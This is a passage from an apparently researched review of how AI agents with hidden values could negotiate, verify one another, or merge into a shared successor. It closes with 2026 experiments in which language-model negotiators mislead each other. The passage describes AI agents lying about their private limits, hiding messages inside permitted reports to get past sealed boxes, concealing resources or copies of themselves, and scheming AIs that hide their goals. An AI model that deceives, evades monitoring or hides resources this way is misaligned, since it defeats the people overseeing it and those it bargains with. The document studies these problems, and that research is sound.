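*0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q*

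to A. This is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below 2/3. So if A thinks strength is less likely than 2/3, it makes the low offer, and a strong B goes to war. The war costs the two sides 0.2 in total, which they could have shared if A had known B's strength.

If B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, war would be easy to avoid. A would offer a strong B 0.6, which is what B expects to get from fighting, and B would accept. A would then keep everything saved by not fighting, but an offer slightly above 0.6 would give B a reason to disclose its strength.

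Now suppose B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A does not know which. If A makes a sneak attack on the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2, but if A attacks the wrong place, A loses 0.15. The two places are equally likely, so A would lose 0.025 on average by guessing and doesn't attack. But B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also see the weak point. After the inspection, A would offer B 0.6 and then attack the weak point anyway, leaving B with 0.4. A strong B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

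An AI would be in B's position if it could prove its values only by handing over its source code or all of its network's weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the code or weights may contain information others can exploit, especially if the network has no cleanly separated parts.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

B could safely admit the inspectors if A had already bound itself to make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study conditional disclosure, in which an agent proves its private information only to a counterpart that is bound to disclose and cooperate too. Each player submits a commitment device that examines the other player's device, then decides whether to disclose its own player's type and what action to take.

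In the war example with *q* = 1/2, the devices could aim for a deal that gives B 0.65 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. Either type of B then gets 0.05 more than it would expect without the deal. A gets 0.35 if B is strong and 0.75 if B is weak, an average of 0.55, compared with the 0.5 it would expect from making the low offer.

The devices enforce the deal in the following way:

1. If both players submit the agreed device, each device recognises the other, both disclose, and both carry out the deal.
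2. If A submits anything else, B's device keeps B's information secret and takes whatever action is worst for A.
3. A then gets no more than the deal would have given it, so it gains nothing by switching.

The main result is a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Under this theorem, the players can reach an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and interim individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan, possibly involving a shared coin toss, would produce it. It is interim individually rational if each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. The players can therefore reach any ex post efficient outcome that is interim individually rational.

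The minimum that this condition guarantees can be low. If B's device fights whatever A offers, A expects 0.6 against a weak B and 0.2 against a strong one, or 0.4 on average. The theorem therefore also allows a deal that gives B 0.75 if strong and 0.35 if weak, leaving A with 0.45 on average. A would have expected 0.5 if neither side could make commitments, so the devices can prevent the war and still leave one side worse off than it would have been without them.

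The theorem does not require incentive compatibility. The economist Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can bind a player's actions but cannot prove its type. In her setting, a stable deal has to be incentive compatible, and the deal of 0.65 and 0.25 is not, because a weak B would claim to be strong. Without proof, any deal that always avoided war would have to give B the same share whether it was weak or strong. A strong B would want at least 0.6, and A would rather make the low offer and risk war.

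With conditional disclosure, B's share depends on what it proves. A weak B would still like the strong type's share, but it cannot prove that it is strong, and A's device will punish it if it proves nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit no longer applies, because it concerns procedures that have to give agents a reason to be honest.

Conditional disclosure can also help when nobody has a weak point to hide. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the good. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each firm can prove its own. In one equilibrium, neither firm proves its valuation, and a firm that values the good at *s* bids *s*²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and expects a gain of 0.32.

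With conditional disclosure, the firms could agree that the one with the lower valuation bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 would then expect a payoff of almost 0.64. The agreement would fail if the firms merely reported their valuations, because the firm with the lower valuation would exaggerate it.

### A program that discloses conditionally

The devices in the theorem recognise only exact copies of the agreed device, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's program that compares texts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed εGroundedFairSIRBot, a program that bases its response on how its counterpart would behave. SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". The program extends Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated action.

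The new program has to decide both whether to disclose and how to act. With two players, it decides whether to disclose roughly as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, it discloses immediately.
2. Otherwise, it simulates both of the counterpart's decisions. It discloses if the counterpart would disclose and carry out its part of the deal.

It then decides how to act:

1. It simulates the counterpart's decision about disclosure. If the counterpart would keep its information secret, the program punishes it.
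2. If the counterpart would disclose, the program carries out its own part immediately with probability ε.
3. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart's action, and carries out its own part only if the counterpart would do the same.

Each simulation may start two more, so they could multiply without end. To prevent this, all simulations at the same depth read the same random number, which makes them stop together. The simulations are certain to stop once the numbers at two successive depths both fall below ε. The programs have no access to their depth, so they cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game.

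If both players submit this program, both are certain to disclose and carry out the deal. But because the program sometimes cooperates without a full check, a cheat will occasionally succeed. The theorem limits the expected gain from cheating to

*δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)*,

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. The term (1 − ε)² is the probability that neither of the first two layers takes its shortcut. With *u* = 1, δ is about 0.23 if ε is 0.1 and 0.02 if ε is 0.01.

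In the war example, each side gains only 0.05 from the deal, so a possible gain of 0.23 from cheating would be far too large. To bring δ below 0.05, ε would have to be below about 0.024. But a smaller ε makes the simulations longer. On average, it takes 110 random numbers to get two in a row below 0.1, and 10,100 to get two in a row below 0.01. If the number of simulations doubled at each depth, no computer could finish them, so a practical version would have to store each simulation's result and reuse it.

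The program is more flexible than an exact match, but it sometimes cuts a simulation short to make sure it stops. When it does, it has a small chance of punishing a counterpart that would have cooperated.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that types are verifiable. For two AIs negotiating a merge, the type would include the utility function, which nobody can yet verify in a neural network. Conditional disclosure could therefore make an AI willing to prove its values, but would not give it a way to do so.

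The players must also share a common prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for each other's possible types. In the war example, A and B would both have to know that A gives B a 50% chance of being strong. Two AIs from different developers might start with different beliefs. They would also have to aim for the same deal out of the many the theorem allows. Each would also need to show that its device controls its behaviour.

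DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard and acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

Sharing a program can reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. A has to read B's program to check the conditions under which B will disclose its values. If the same code contains those values, A will learn them before agreeing to anything.

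### Separate modules and sealed boxes

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an AI could have separate modules for its strategy and its private information, and reveal only the strategy module. If B could also prove one piece of private information without revealing the rest, such as its strength but not its weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough to prevent the war. But today's neural networks are not cleanly separated into such modules.

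The other suggestion is a sealed box. Each AI puts a copy of itself inside. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world, and they report only what each AI's device would disclose and do. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The AIs need to trust only the box's security, because it does not judge or negotiate.

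That security would be hard to guarantee, because a copy could hide a message inside a permitted report. In the war example, A's copy could reveal which of the two places is the weak point with a single bit, for example by choosing between two equally good ways of wording the deal. A safer box would allow only a few fixed outputs.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a similar box for an inventor and an investor. The investor will not pay for an idea before seeing it, but could then use it without paying. So each sends an AI agent into a secure enclave, the protected part of a processor described earlier. The inventor's agent reveals the idea and the agents bargain. The enclave then either releases the idea and the payment together or deletes everything.

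Suppose the idea is worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. If the inventor fears theft, it reveals nothing and gets 0.4. With the enclave, the agents split the gain of 0.6 equally under Nash's rule, so the investor pays the inventor 0.7 and keeps 0.3.

Enclaves can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues also consider splitting a secret among enclaves from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, and detection brings a penalty *C*, the secret is safe as long as its value is at most

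*kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ*.

With a 50% chance of detection, a single enclave protects a secret worth up to *C*, and a scheme that needs three colluders protects one worth up to 21*C*. The recommendation for a more valuable secret is to reveal only part of it. An AI's full utility function might be that valuable. If a rival could use it to defeat the AI completely, no realistic penalty on a chip company would be large enough to protect it.

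### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography might let two AIs negotiate without showing each other their values. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data to one another. A and B could each enter their utilities for the three projects and learn only that the answer is Y. This would protect B's numbers from A, but A could still lie by entering 1, 0.4 and 0, and B would be even less likely to notice.

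A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use such proofs in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* to let a seller commit to the rules of a sale while keeping them secret. A seller may want this because the rules can reveal private information. For example, if a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and 1. A buyer who sees a price of 0.7 can work out that the cost is 0.4.

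Their protocol has three steps:

1. The seller sends a string of numbers that fixes the rules without revealing them, along with a proof that the rules have certain properties, such as incentive compatibility.
2. The buyer reports its valuation.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rules fixed in the first step.

The older solution is to trust a mediator. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to learn how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, but the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. The cryptographic version needs no lawyer, but it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve and that neither party has extraordinary computing power. Even then, it has a tiny chance of failing. An AI far more capable than its counterpart might break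 it.

With similar tools, B could commit to a list of utilities and prove a single fact about it, for example that Y is worth at least 0.5. It might also prove that its negotiating program never rewards a counterpart for lying. But B could commit to a false list and still prove facts about the numbers on it. To prove that the list matches its values, B would need to prove something about the network that makes its decisions, so the authenticity problem returns.

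### Agents that can forget

Unlike a human negotiator, an AI might be able to unlearn a secret. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned and let others see that they have forgotten it. In one example, two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither can use it to plan an attack. Each country could therefore let the other's general see everything.

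Forgetting can also benefit the agent that forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers, it charges 0.3 on the first day and raises the price to 0.6 on the second if the customer bought. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if they value the item at 0.6 or more. The shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If the customer knows that the shop will forget, the shop can charge 0.5 on both days and earn an average of 0.5.

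Two AIs that expected to bargain repeatedly would have a similar problem, since A could use what B reveals in one deal against B in the next. B might reveal more if A could prove that it would forget the information after each deal.

Schlegel and Sun propose running the agents in secure enclaves, which would delete the secrets afterwards. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted data from enclaves by observing the timing of operations and patterns of memory use. A would also have to show that no other copy of it had received the information. A merge would make some of this easier, because the agents would need to forget the secrets only if the talks failed. If the talks succeeded, both utility functions would go into the joint successor.

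### Do AI agents respond to such protections?

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models would reveal more if they believed they were in a secure enclave. Ten models acted as agents for inventors, and each answered a potential buyer's question about an invention. The researchers varied what they told the agent about its surroundings. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, scored all 2,000 answers, including its own, from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

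| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and a check confirmed this | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the check failed | 0.091 |

On average, a bare claim of security raised disclosure almost as much as a claim backed by a successful check. All ten models revealed less when the check failed, but their responses to a successful check varied. Compared with the bare claim, a successful check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.403 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.531.

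Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognise signs of danger but cannot reliably confirm that they are safe. Some of the models' caution was reasonable, because none of them was really in an enclave and the researchers had written the result of the check themselves. A language model knows about its surroundings only what appears in its input, so whoever controls the input can fake a successful check. The models' willingness to believe the unsupported claim is more worrying, because a dishonest counterpart could easily make such a claim.

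Models also seem to be poor at revealing just enough information. In the party game *The Chameleon*, all the players but one know a secret word. They give clues to work out who doesn't know it, while trying not to make the word obvious. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information* (2025), the language models that knew the word won less than 6% of games in nearly every pairing of models. They often identified the uninformed player, but their clues gave the word away. An AI that tried to hint at its values in conversation might also reveal too much.

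### The listener can be exploited too

Verification protects A from lies, but B can still choose which truths to tell. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. Public knowledge of the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If an adviser always reveals the situation, the defender wins half the time, no better than without an adviser. If the adviser reveals only the two situations that favour the defender, the defender wins 75% of the time.

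An agent can also influence its counterpart by truthfully announcing its own future moves. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a cautious player, A, that always picks the option with the best guaranteed result. In their simplest example, A moves left or right, and then B chooses between two outcomes. Moving left gives A either 0 or 2, and moving right gives it either 1 or 3. A moves right because that guarantees at least 1. B then picks the outcome it prefers, which gives A 3 and B 2.

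Suppose B first commits to choosing the outcome worth 2 to A if A moves left. Moving left now guarantees A a payoff of 2, so A moves left. The commitment raises B's payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers A's from 3 to 2, even if A can verify everything B told it.

B needs few announcements to do this, even in longer games. If each player makes *n* choices between two options, B can bring about any outcome reachable in this way with at most *n* announcements. With ten choices each, the game has more than a million possible endings, but B needs at most ten announcements.

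The method fails if the outcome that B rules out isn't the worst one for A, because A's guarantee does not improve and it has no reason to change its move. The method also depends on A considering only guaranteed results. If A knew B's payoffs, it could predict that moving right would give it 3, and would ignore the announcement. Without knowing them, A could ask B to commit to a choice after a move to the right as well, but B would have no reason to agree.

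## Can two AIs reach a safe agreement without verifying each other's values?

If A can't confirm B's values or safely rely on what B chooses to reveal, A can look for a deal that protects it whatever B wants. The most ambitious option is for both AIs to build a successor together and give it everything they own, so that neither has the means to break the agreement. Less drastic options leave both AIs in place and make cheating detectable or unrewarding.

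### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman suggested a way for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, what code it runs. A builds a replacement for itself while B watches and sees which code goes into it. A then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down, so B never has to find out what code the old A was running.

Dai realised that the same procedure could merge two AIs:

1. A and B bargain over the successor's design, including the weights on their utility functions.
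2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it, perhaps gradually.
4. Both originals shut down.

The two AIs can inspect the construction of a shared successor instead of each other's values. They can choose a design that is easy to check, and each can refuse any component it does not understand. Neither has to prove that it is honest, because a dishonest AI can do little harm if it has no resources left when the successor starts work.

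A forum discussion of Dai's idea reduced it to a game in which each side submits a joint plan and a fallback action. If the two plans match, a machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, each side takes its fallback action. In the example of the two charitable funds, both could submit the plan "both give to climate" with the fallback "clean my own streets", and neither would gain by submitting a different plan.

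The participants worked out which outcomes are stable when plans can include a shared coin toss. Programs that read each other's code can sustain the same outcomes, so the two methods are equally good at enforcing a deal. Dai wanted only to replace the courts that enforce contracts and treated bargaining as a separate problem.

### What the builders still have to check

Each AI still has to state its own values precisely. Some of the language models described earlier made consistent choices but could not describe the preferences behind them. An AI with that fault could lose badly in a merger even if its counterpart were honest. It might notice the mistake during a series of trades and stop, but after a merger the original AI would no longer exist to correct it.

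The builders also have to detect tampering. One forum participant proposed a form of "split and choose", in which A and B make ten copies of the successor, take nine apart and run the tenth. If B has tampered with one copy, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that they run that copy. If B has tampered with all ten, A will find out, provided that A can recognise tampering.

The choice of copy has to be random, and neither side should be able to rig it. Each AI could seal a number from 0 to 9, then both open their numbers and add them. The last digit of the sum determines the copy. If either AI chose its number at random, every copy is equally likely. The numbers are sealed because an AI that saw the other's number first could choose its own to get the result it wanted.

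Split and choose would not reveal a flaw in the design itself, since A would already have approved the design and all ten copies would share the flaw. This is a serious gap if the successor is a neural network, because building one means training it. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes how a developer that trains a model alone could present false or partial training data without anyone else being able to tell. Joint training would solve that problem, since A could observe the data being used. But A would know only how the network had been trained, and the network might still have a hidden objective.

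*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a facility where parties who do not trust each other could jointly monitor AI computing. The facility would disclose only information they had agreed on in advance, and confidential data would never leave it, even in encrypted form. A comment on the forum version of the overview points out that such a scheme governs only the computers enrolled in it. If monitoring makes work slow and expensive, people have a strong incentive to do their serious work elsewhere.

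Two merging AIs would have the same problem if one of them held back resources. Suppose B declares and hands over 100 units but hides another 50. The successor then works for both AIs, but B can still use the hidden 50 only for itself.

B's incentives change during the talks. Before the weights are settled, B wants to look strong, and Critch notes that a party may exaggerate what it could get without a deal to win a higher weight. Once they are settled, B would rather look poor. A could insist that B hand over everything it has claimed to have, which would expose a bluff such as fake missiles but not anything B had never mentioned. A might find a hidden factory by looking for its power supply, but a copy of B on a small storage device would be much harder to find.

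In a later forum exchange, one participant said that in their business experience almost every deal involves some cheating, and the method is new each time. Another replied that AIs could devise a merging process far more secure than anything people could design. That may be true, but a more capable counterpart could also devise better ways to cheat.

### Who transfers first?

Even with a perfect successor, an AI takes a risk if it transfers its resources before its counterpart does. Dai proposed programming the successor with a fallback so that neither AI loses anything by going first. If B fails to transfer, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if A fails to transfer, it acts as B would have.

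This works only if the successor can tell whether each transfer is complete. If it cannot, the AIs could limit the risk by transferring in stages. Suppose each side has to hand over 100 units and the merger is worth 20 to each. In a single exchange, a cheat would keep 100 and forgo a gain of 20. So they divide the transfer into 20 slices of 5, and both sides hand over each slice at the same time. If one side withholds a slice, the transfer stops.

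| When the gain arrives | Cheating on the last slice wins | Cheating on the last slice loses |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 on completion | 5 | 20 |
| 1 with each slice | 5 | 1 |

Both sides will finish the transfer if the gain arrives only on completion. If they instead gain 1 per slice, both will cheat on slice 20, the last one. Each can foresee this, so at slice 19 neither has a later gain to protect, and cheating again wins 5 and loses 1. The same reasoning applies to every earlier slice, so neither side hands over anything.

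Small slices are therefore not enough, but the parties need to postpone only part of the gain. If 5 of the 20 units arrive on completion and the other 15 arrive at 0.75 per slice, cheating on the last slice wins 5 units but forfeits 5.75. Some mergers may follow this pattern naturally. For example, if the main benefit is the end of an arms race, most of it may come only when neither side can fight.

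Legal privileges, obligations to third parties and large factories may have to be transferred all at once rather than in slices. If A's last contribution is a factory worth 30, A gains more by keeping it than by completing a merger worth 20.

### Successors for parties with different beliefs

Two AIs that agree on a successor's design may still disagree about the world in which it will act. A successor that gives each party's utility a fixed weight then wastes some possible gains, as in the example of Alice and Bob, who disagreed about the colour of a cake. Critch showed that an efficient successor must instead multiply each party's starting weight by the probability, under that party's beliefs, of everything the successor has observed so far. It then maximises the sum of the two expected utilities using these new weights.

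Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees a red cake. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.45. Bob had given it 0.1, so his becomes 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an even split scores 20, so the robot gives it all to her. If the cake is green, Bob gets it all.

The shifts accumulate over time. Suppose A believes an event has a 60% chance of happening on each occasion, and B believes the chance is 40%. If it happens on 12 of the first 20 occasions, A's weight grows about fivefold relative to B's. A merger that began with equal weights would then give A about 84% of the total weight.

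B may lose most of its influence even though its values haven't changed. Critch compares this to settling a bet. If Alice is 90% sure that some event will happen tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that it won't, both will gladly give Alice's values more weight if it happens and Bob's more weight if it doesn't. If they refuse such bets, they miss an agreement that both would prefer when they bargain.

The rule also gives each AI more to verify, because the successor's observations need as much protection as its code. The robot's decision depends on its sensor readings, so if Alice secretly kept some resources, she could influence that decision by shining a red light on the cake.

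Critch also assumes that neither party wants to revise its beliefs after hearing the other's. This assumption would fail if Bob suspected that Alice had already seen the cake, because he should then treat her confidence as evidence and decline the bet. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for such information, but leaves open how to arrange this and how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs.

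### Escrow and reputation

Most deals would not justify a merger. A could instead pay B for a service through escrow, where a third party holds the payment until B has done the work. The 5 units that arrive on completion in the staged transfer serve the same purpose.

Escrow works only if whoever holds the payment can eventually observe whether B did what it promised. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies this to deals between people and AIs that may be scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing loyal. People could withhold an AI's payment until they could judge its cooperation. In the paper's opening scenario, a safety team has no idea whether its newest AI is scheming, so it would need terms that worked in either case.

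A still has to know something about B's values, though not its full utility function. It has to know that B wants the payment or, if B instead pays a deposit as a guarantee of good behaviour, that B would mind losing it. If B secretly considers the deposit worthless, the deposit will not deter B from cheating when it could gain by doing so.

The AIs also need somebody to hold the payment. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes an arrangement for an AI that has no legal standing. The AI names several people it trusts, and its developer signs contracts to compensate them. Each person promises to spend the money as the AI asks. If the developer refuses to pay, they can sue and spend the settlement on the AI's behalf. A court can enforce the contracts but not the personal promises, which depend on each person's honesty and reputation. The AI can reduce the risk from broken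 promises by choosing more than one person.

Reputation can keep an agent honest only if future partners learn how it behaved and recognise it when they meet it again. An AI that can return under a new name has less to lose by cheating. The agent must also expect enough future business. Suppose each honest deal is worth 1, cheating wins 5 but ends all later deals, and after each honest deal there is a probability *p* of another. Honesty is then worth 1/(1 − *p*) in total, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 80%. Reputation does little to keep AIs honest in a merger, because both originals shut down and have no later deals to protect.

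### Mediators and enforced plans

A mediator can coordinate the parties' actions as well as hold their money. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, describe earlier systems in which a mediator recommends actions that benefit the group, and each agent may follow the recommendation or act alone. They warn that this may not work when the group's interests conflict sharply with those of its members. Contracts can instead give agents incentives to cooperate, but someone must be able to change the agents' rewards.

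Their own system does without a mediator that favours the group. At every step of a game:

1. Each agent proposes its own next action.
2. Each sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out the proposals. If any agent refuses, all choose freely.

In the example of the charitable funds, both could propose giving to climate and then commit. Neither fund risks being the only one to give, because the plan is cancelled if either refuses. Zhu and colleagues prove that under these rules, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that no other equilibrium is better for either player. In their experiments, agents that learned with this system earned more than those that learned with contracts or mediators.

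The agents have to disclose only what they propose to do next, not their values, code or plans for other situations. But the game software monitors every action and can force an agent to do what it agreed to do. Two AIs outside a simulation would need something that could do both.

A neutral third party may also be hard to find. In 2008, Dai suggested that minds that could not merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common utility function, with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. He expected that larger and larger groups might form this way, but the process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

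### Arenas for negotiator programs

An AI could also send a program to negotiate in its place. In a forum debate about whether powerful AIs could cooperate, one participant described an arena where such programs read and reason about each other. The arena outputs only the result. The AIs themselves don't need to be inspectable, and even humans could take part.

Another participant objected that an AI would send a negotiator that did not know its sender's real goals. The negotiator would sincerely seek the largest concessions it could get, and the AI would later ignore the result. The defender replied that no negotiating procedure is worth discussing if the parties will not respect the outcome, and that in the arena they at least do not need to expose their code.

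Having AIs submit programs to negotiate for them in a shared arena addresses secrecy but leaves two other problems. The arena provides no way to check whether a program represents its sender's true values, so AIs gain as much by exaggerating as they would in direct talks. It also cannot enforce the result unless it controls the resources at stake. The parties therefore have to observe that the arena ran their programs unaltered and that each side complied with the result.

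Another suggestion in the debate was that A might check an arena's hardware remotely by timing a program. A sends the arena a program that takes 10 seconds to run on the processor the arena supposedly uses and then returns a coded answer. If the fastest imitation of that processor would take 20 seconds, an answer after 10.5 seconds suggests that the real processor ran the program. B could still fool A with altered chips or a faster way to imitate the processor.

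The parties could avoid relying on a single operator by running the arena on many computers. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues examine systems that use cryptography to hold agents to their promises without a central authority. Such systems already coordinate trading algorithms that face hostile opponents, with incentives of several million to billions of dollars. These conditions are a tougher test than most laboratory experiments on cooperation between AIs.

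Sun and colleagues use the same markets as a warning. On a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, whoever decides their order can profit from it. For example, an operator who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price that follows. Economists call such profits maximal extractable value. If an arena's operators saw the AIs' offers early, they could exploit the AIs in this way while following all the arena's written rules.

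A blockchain can confirm that one party transferred a digital asset to another. If a deal depends on events outside the blockchain, such as dismantling a weapon or finishing a factory, the parties also need trustworthy inspectors or sensors to report whether those events happened.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

Even with perfect enforcement, A and B may fail to agree on who should get what. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for agreements that don't require settling this question. Such an agreement, called a safe Pareto improvement, changes the game so that, however the players would have resolved the original, none ends up worse off and sometimes at least one is better off.

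In their example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting sea ice. Each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, that country wins the disputed part, but if both do, they fight.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
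| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each country may be confident that it would get about 5. No fixed outcome can satisfy both, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play the game on paper first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announce", and they turn over their papers together. They then carry out real moves that produce the payoffs in the last column.

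Suppose the first country wrote "navy" and the second wrote "announce". They hold a lottery for control of more of the seaway than either could normally claim. The first country has a 2/3 chance of winning and the second has a 1/3 chance. The result is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, so the first country expects 5 and the second expects 2. Without an agreement, neither would claim so much, because international outrage would make the claim backfire.

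Each payoff on paper is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. The two games therefore have the same structure, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries would make the same choices in both. When both countries write "navy", the formula gives a payoff of −4, which they could produce with an even chance of war or joint control. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 instead, but both figures are better than the original −10.

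This can be enforced without looking inside anyone's mind, because an outsider can see what the countries wrote, how the lottery came out and what they did afterwards. A court could punish a breach, or the threat of a bad reputation could deter one. In earlier work on safe Pareto improvements, the players send representatives with altered utility functions. That requires proof that each representative follows its new function, which is the kind of verification the two AIs wanted to avoid.

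The countries still have to know each other's payoffs. Each can check from its own column that the agreement never leaves it worse off if both choose as before. But if the second country's real payoffs differ from those in the table, the paper game may not have the same structure for it, and it may choose differently. A country that would have announced might then face a rival that has switched to sending its navy.

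Many disputes have no solution of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game with lotteries, a suitable paper game exists if every outcome the players might otherwise reach could be improved. None exists if two or more of those outcomes are already efficient and have different payoffs. The new payoffs must be a rescaled version of the old ones, and a rescaling that keeps two different payoffs fixed for a player must keep all of that player's payoffs fixed.

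The three-project example fails this test. Suppose A might hold out for X and B for Z. If one gives in, they get X or Z, both of which are efficient. If neither gives in, there is no deal and both get 0. A paper game cannot improve on the no-deal outcome without making one of the other outcomes worse for A or B.

If each player could credibly reveal what it would have done without any agreement, they could promise to replace every inefficient outcome with a better one, such as Y in place of no deal. But A can't observe an intention that B never acts on. B could claim that it would have held out for Z when it would really have given in, so A would again need to see how B makes its decisions.

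The players can also promise not to take certain actions, as when both countries scrap their navies. Such promises are easy to check, but deciding whether any set of them would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game.

### Agents that cannot communicate

All these arrangements need some contact between the parties. In a 2017 paper, Oesterheld argued that agents might cooperate even if they are too far apart in a very large universe to ever exchange a message or observe each other. If a distant agent reasons in much the same way as A, A's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other agent cooperates too. Both could then pursue a compromise between their values, much as a joint successor would.

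A would have to work out the compromise without hearing from the other agents. It could treat its own values as a small sample and consider which values evolution and culture tend to produce, but Oesterheld argued that such evidence supports only weak conclusions about what distant agents want. A also cannot check that those agents reason as it does, or that they keep to the compromise.

With weak evidence about B's values, A can choose a compromise that serves B poorly. Suppose that, for the three projects X, Y and Z, A thinks B's values are equally likely to be (0.3, 0.8, 1) or (1, 0.8, 0.3). The expected sums of A's and B's values are then 1.65 for X, 1.6 for Y and 0.75 for Z, so A chooses X in good faith. If B has the first set of values, it gets 0.3 instead of the 0.8 it would have got from Y, and it has no way to tell A about the mistake.

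## How do current AI agents behave when they bargain over hidden preferences?

Economists expect a bargainer to misreport its private information when lying benefits it. They also expect a bargainer that knows more about the other side to take most of the gains. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested language models on both points. They gave AI agents private values, let them negotiate in writing and compared their claims with the truth. The agents often misled each other, but the better-informed agents frequently ended up with less.

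### Haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bought and sold ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each agent had a private limit, the highest price the buyer should pay or the lowest the seller should accept. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was equally likely to fall anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00.

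Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If that never happened, both got nothing.

The researchers also varied whether each agent knew the other's limit. Both knew it in one condition, neither did in another, only the buyer did in a third, and only the seller did in a fourth. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Five models each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves, 80 in each condition.

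GPT-5.2 then scored the conversations on two scales from 0 to 4, with access to the true limits. An honesty score of 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 meant a misleading claim that was technically true, and 2 meant that the agent kept quiet without misleading anyone. A credulity score of 2 meant that the agent questioned claims it could not check, and higher scores meant more trust.

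When only one agent knew both limits, its average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. Its counterpart's average credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69. The misleading agent did worse than the trusting one, despite its better information. The table shows the seller's average share of the possible gain, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Both know the limits | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
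|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 61.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

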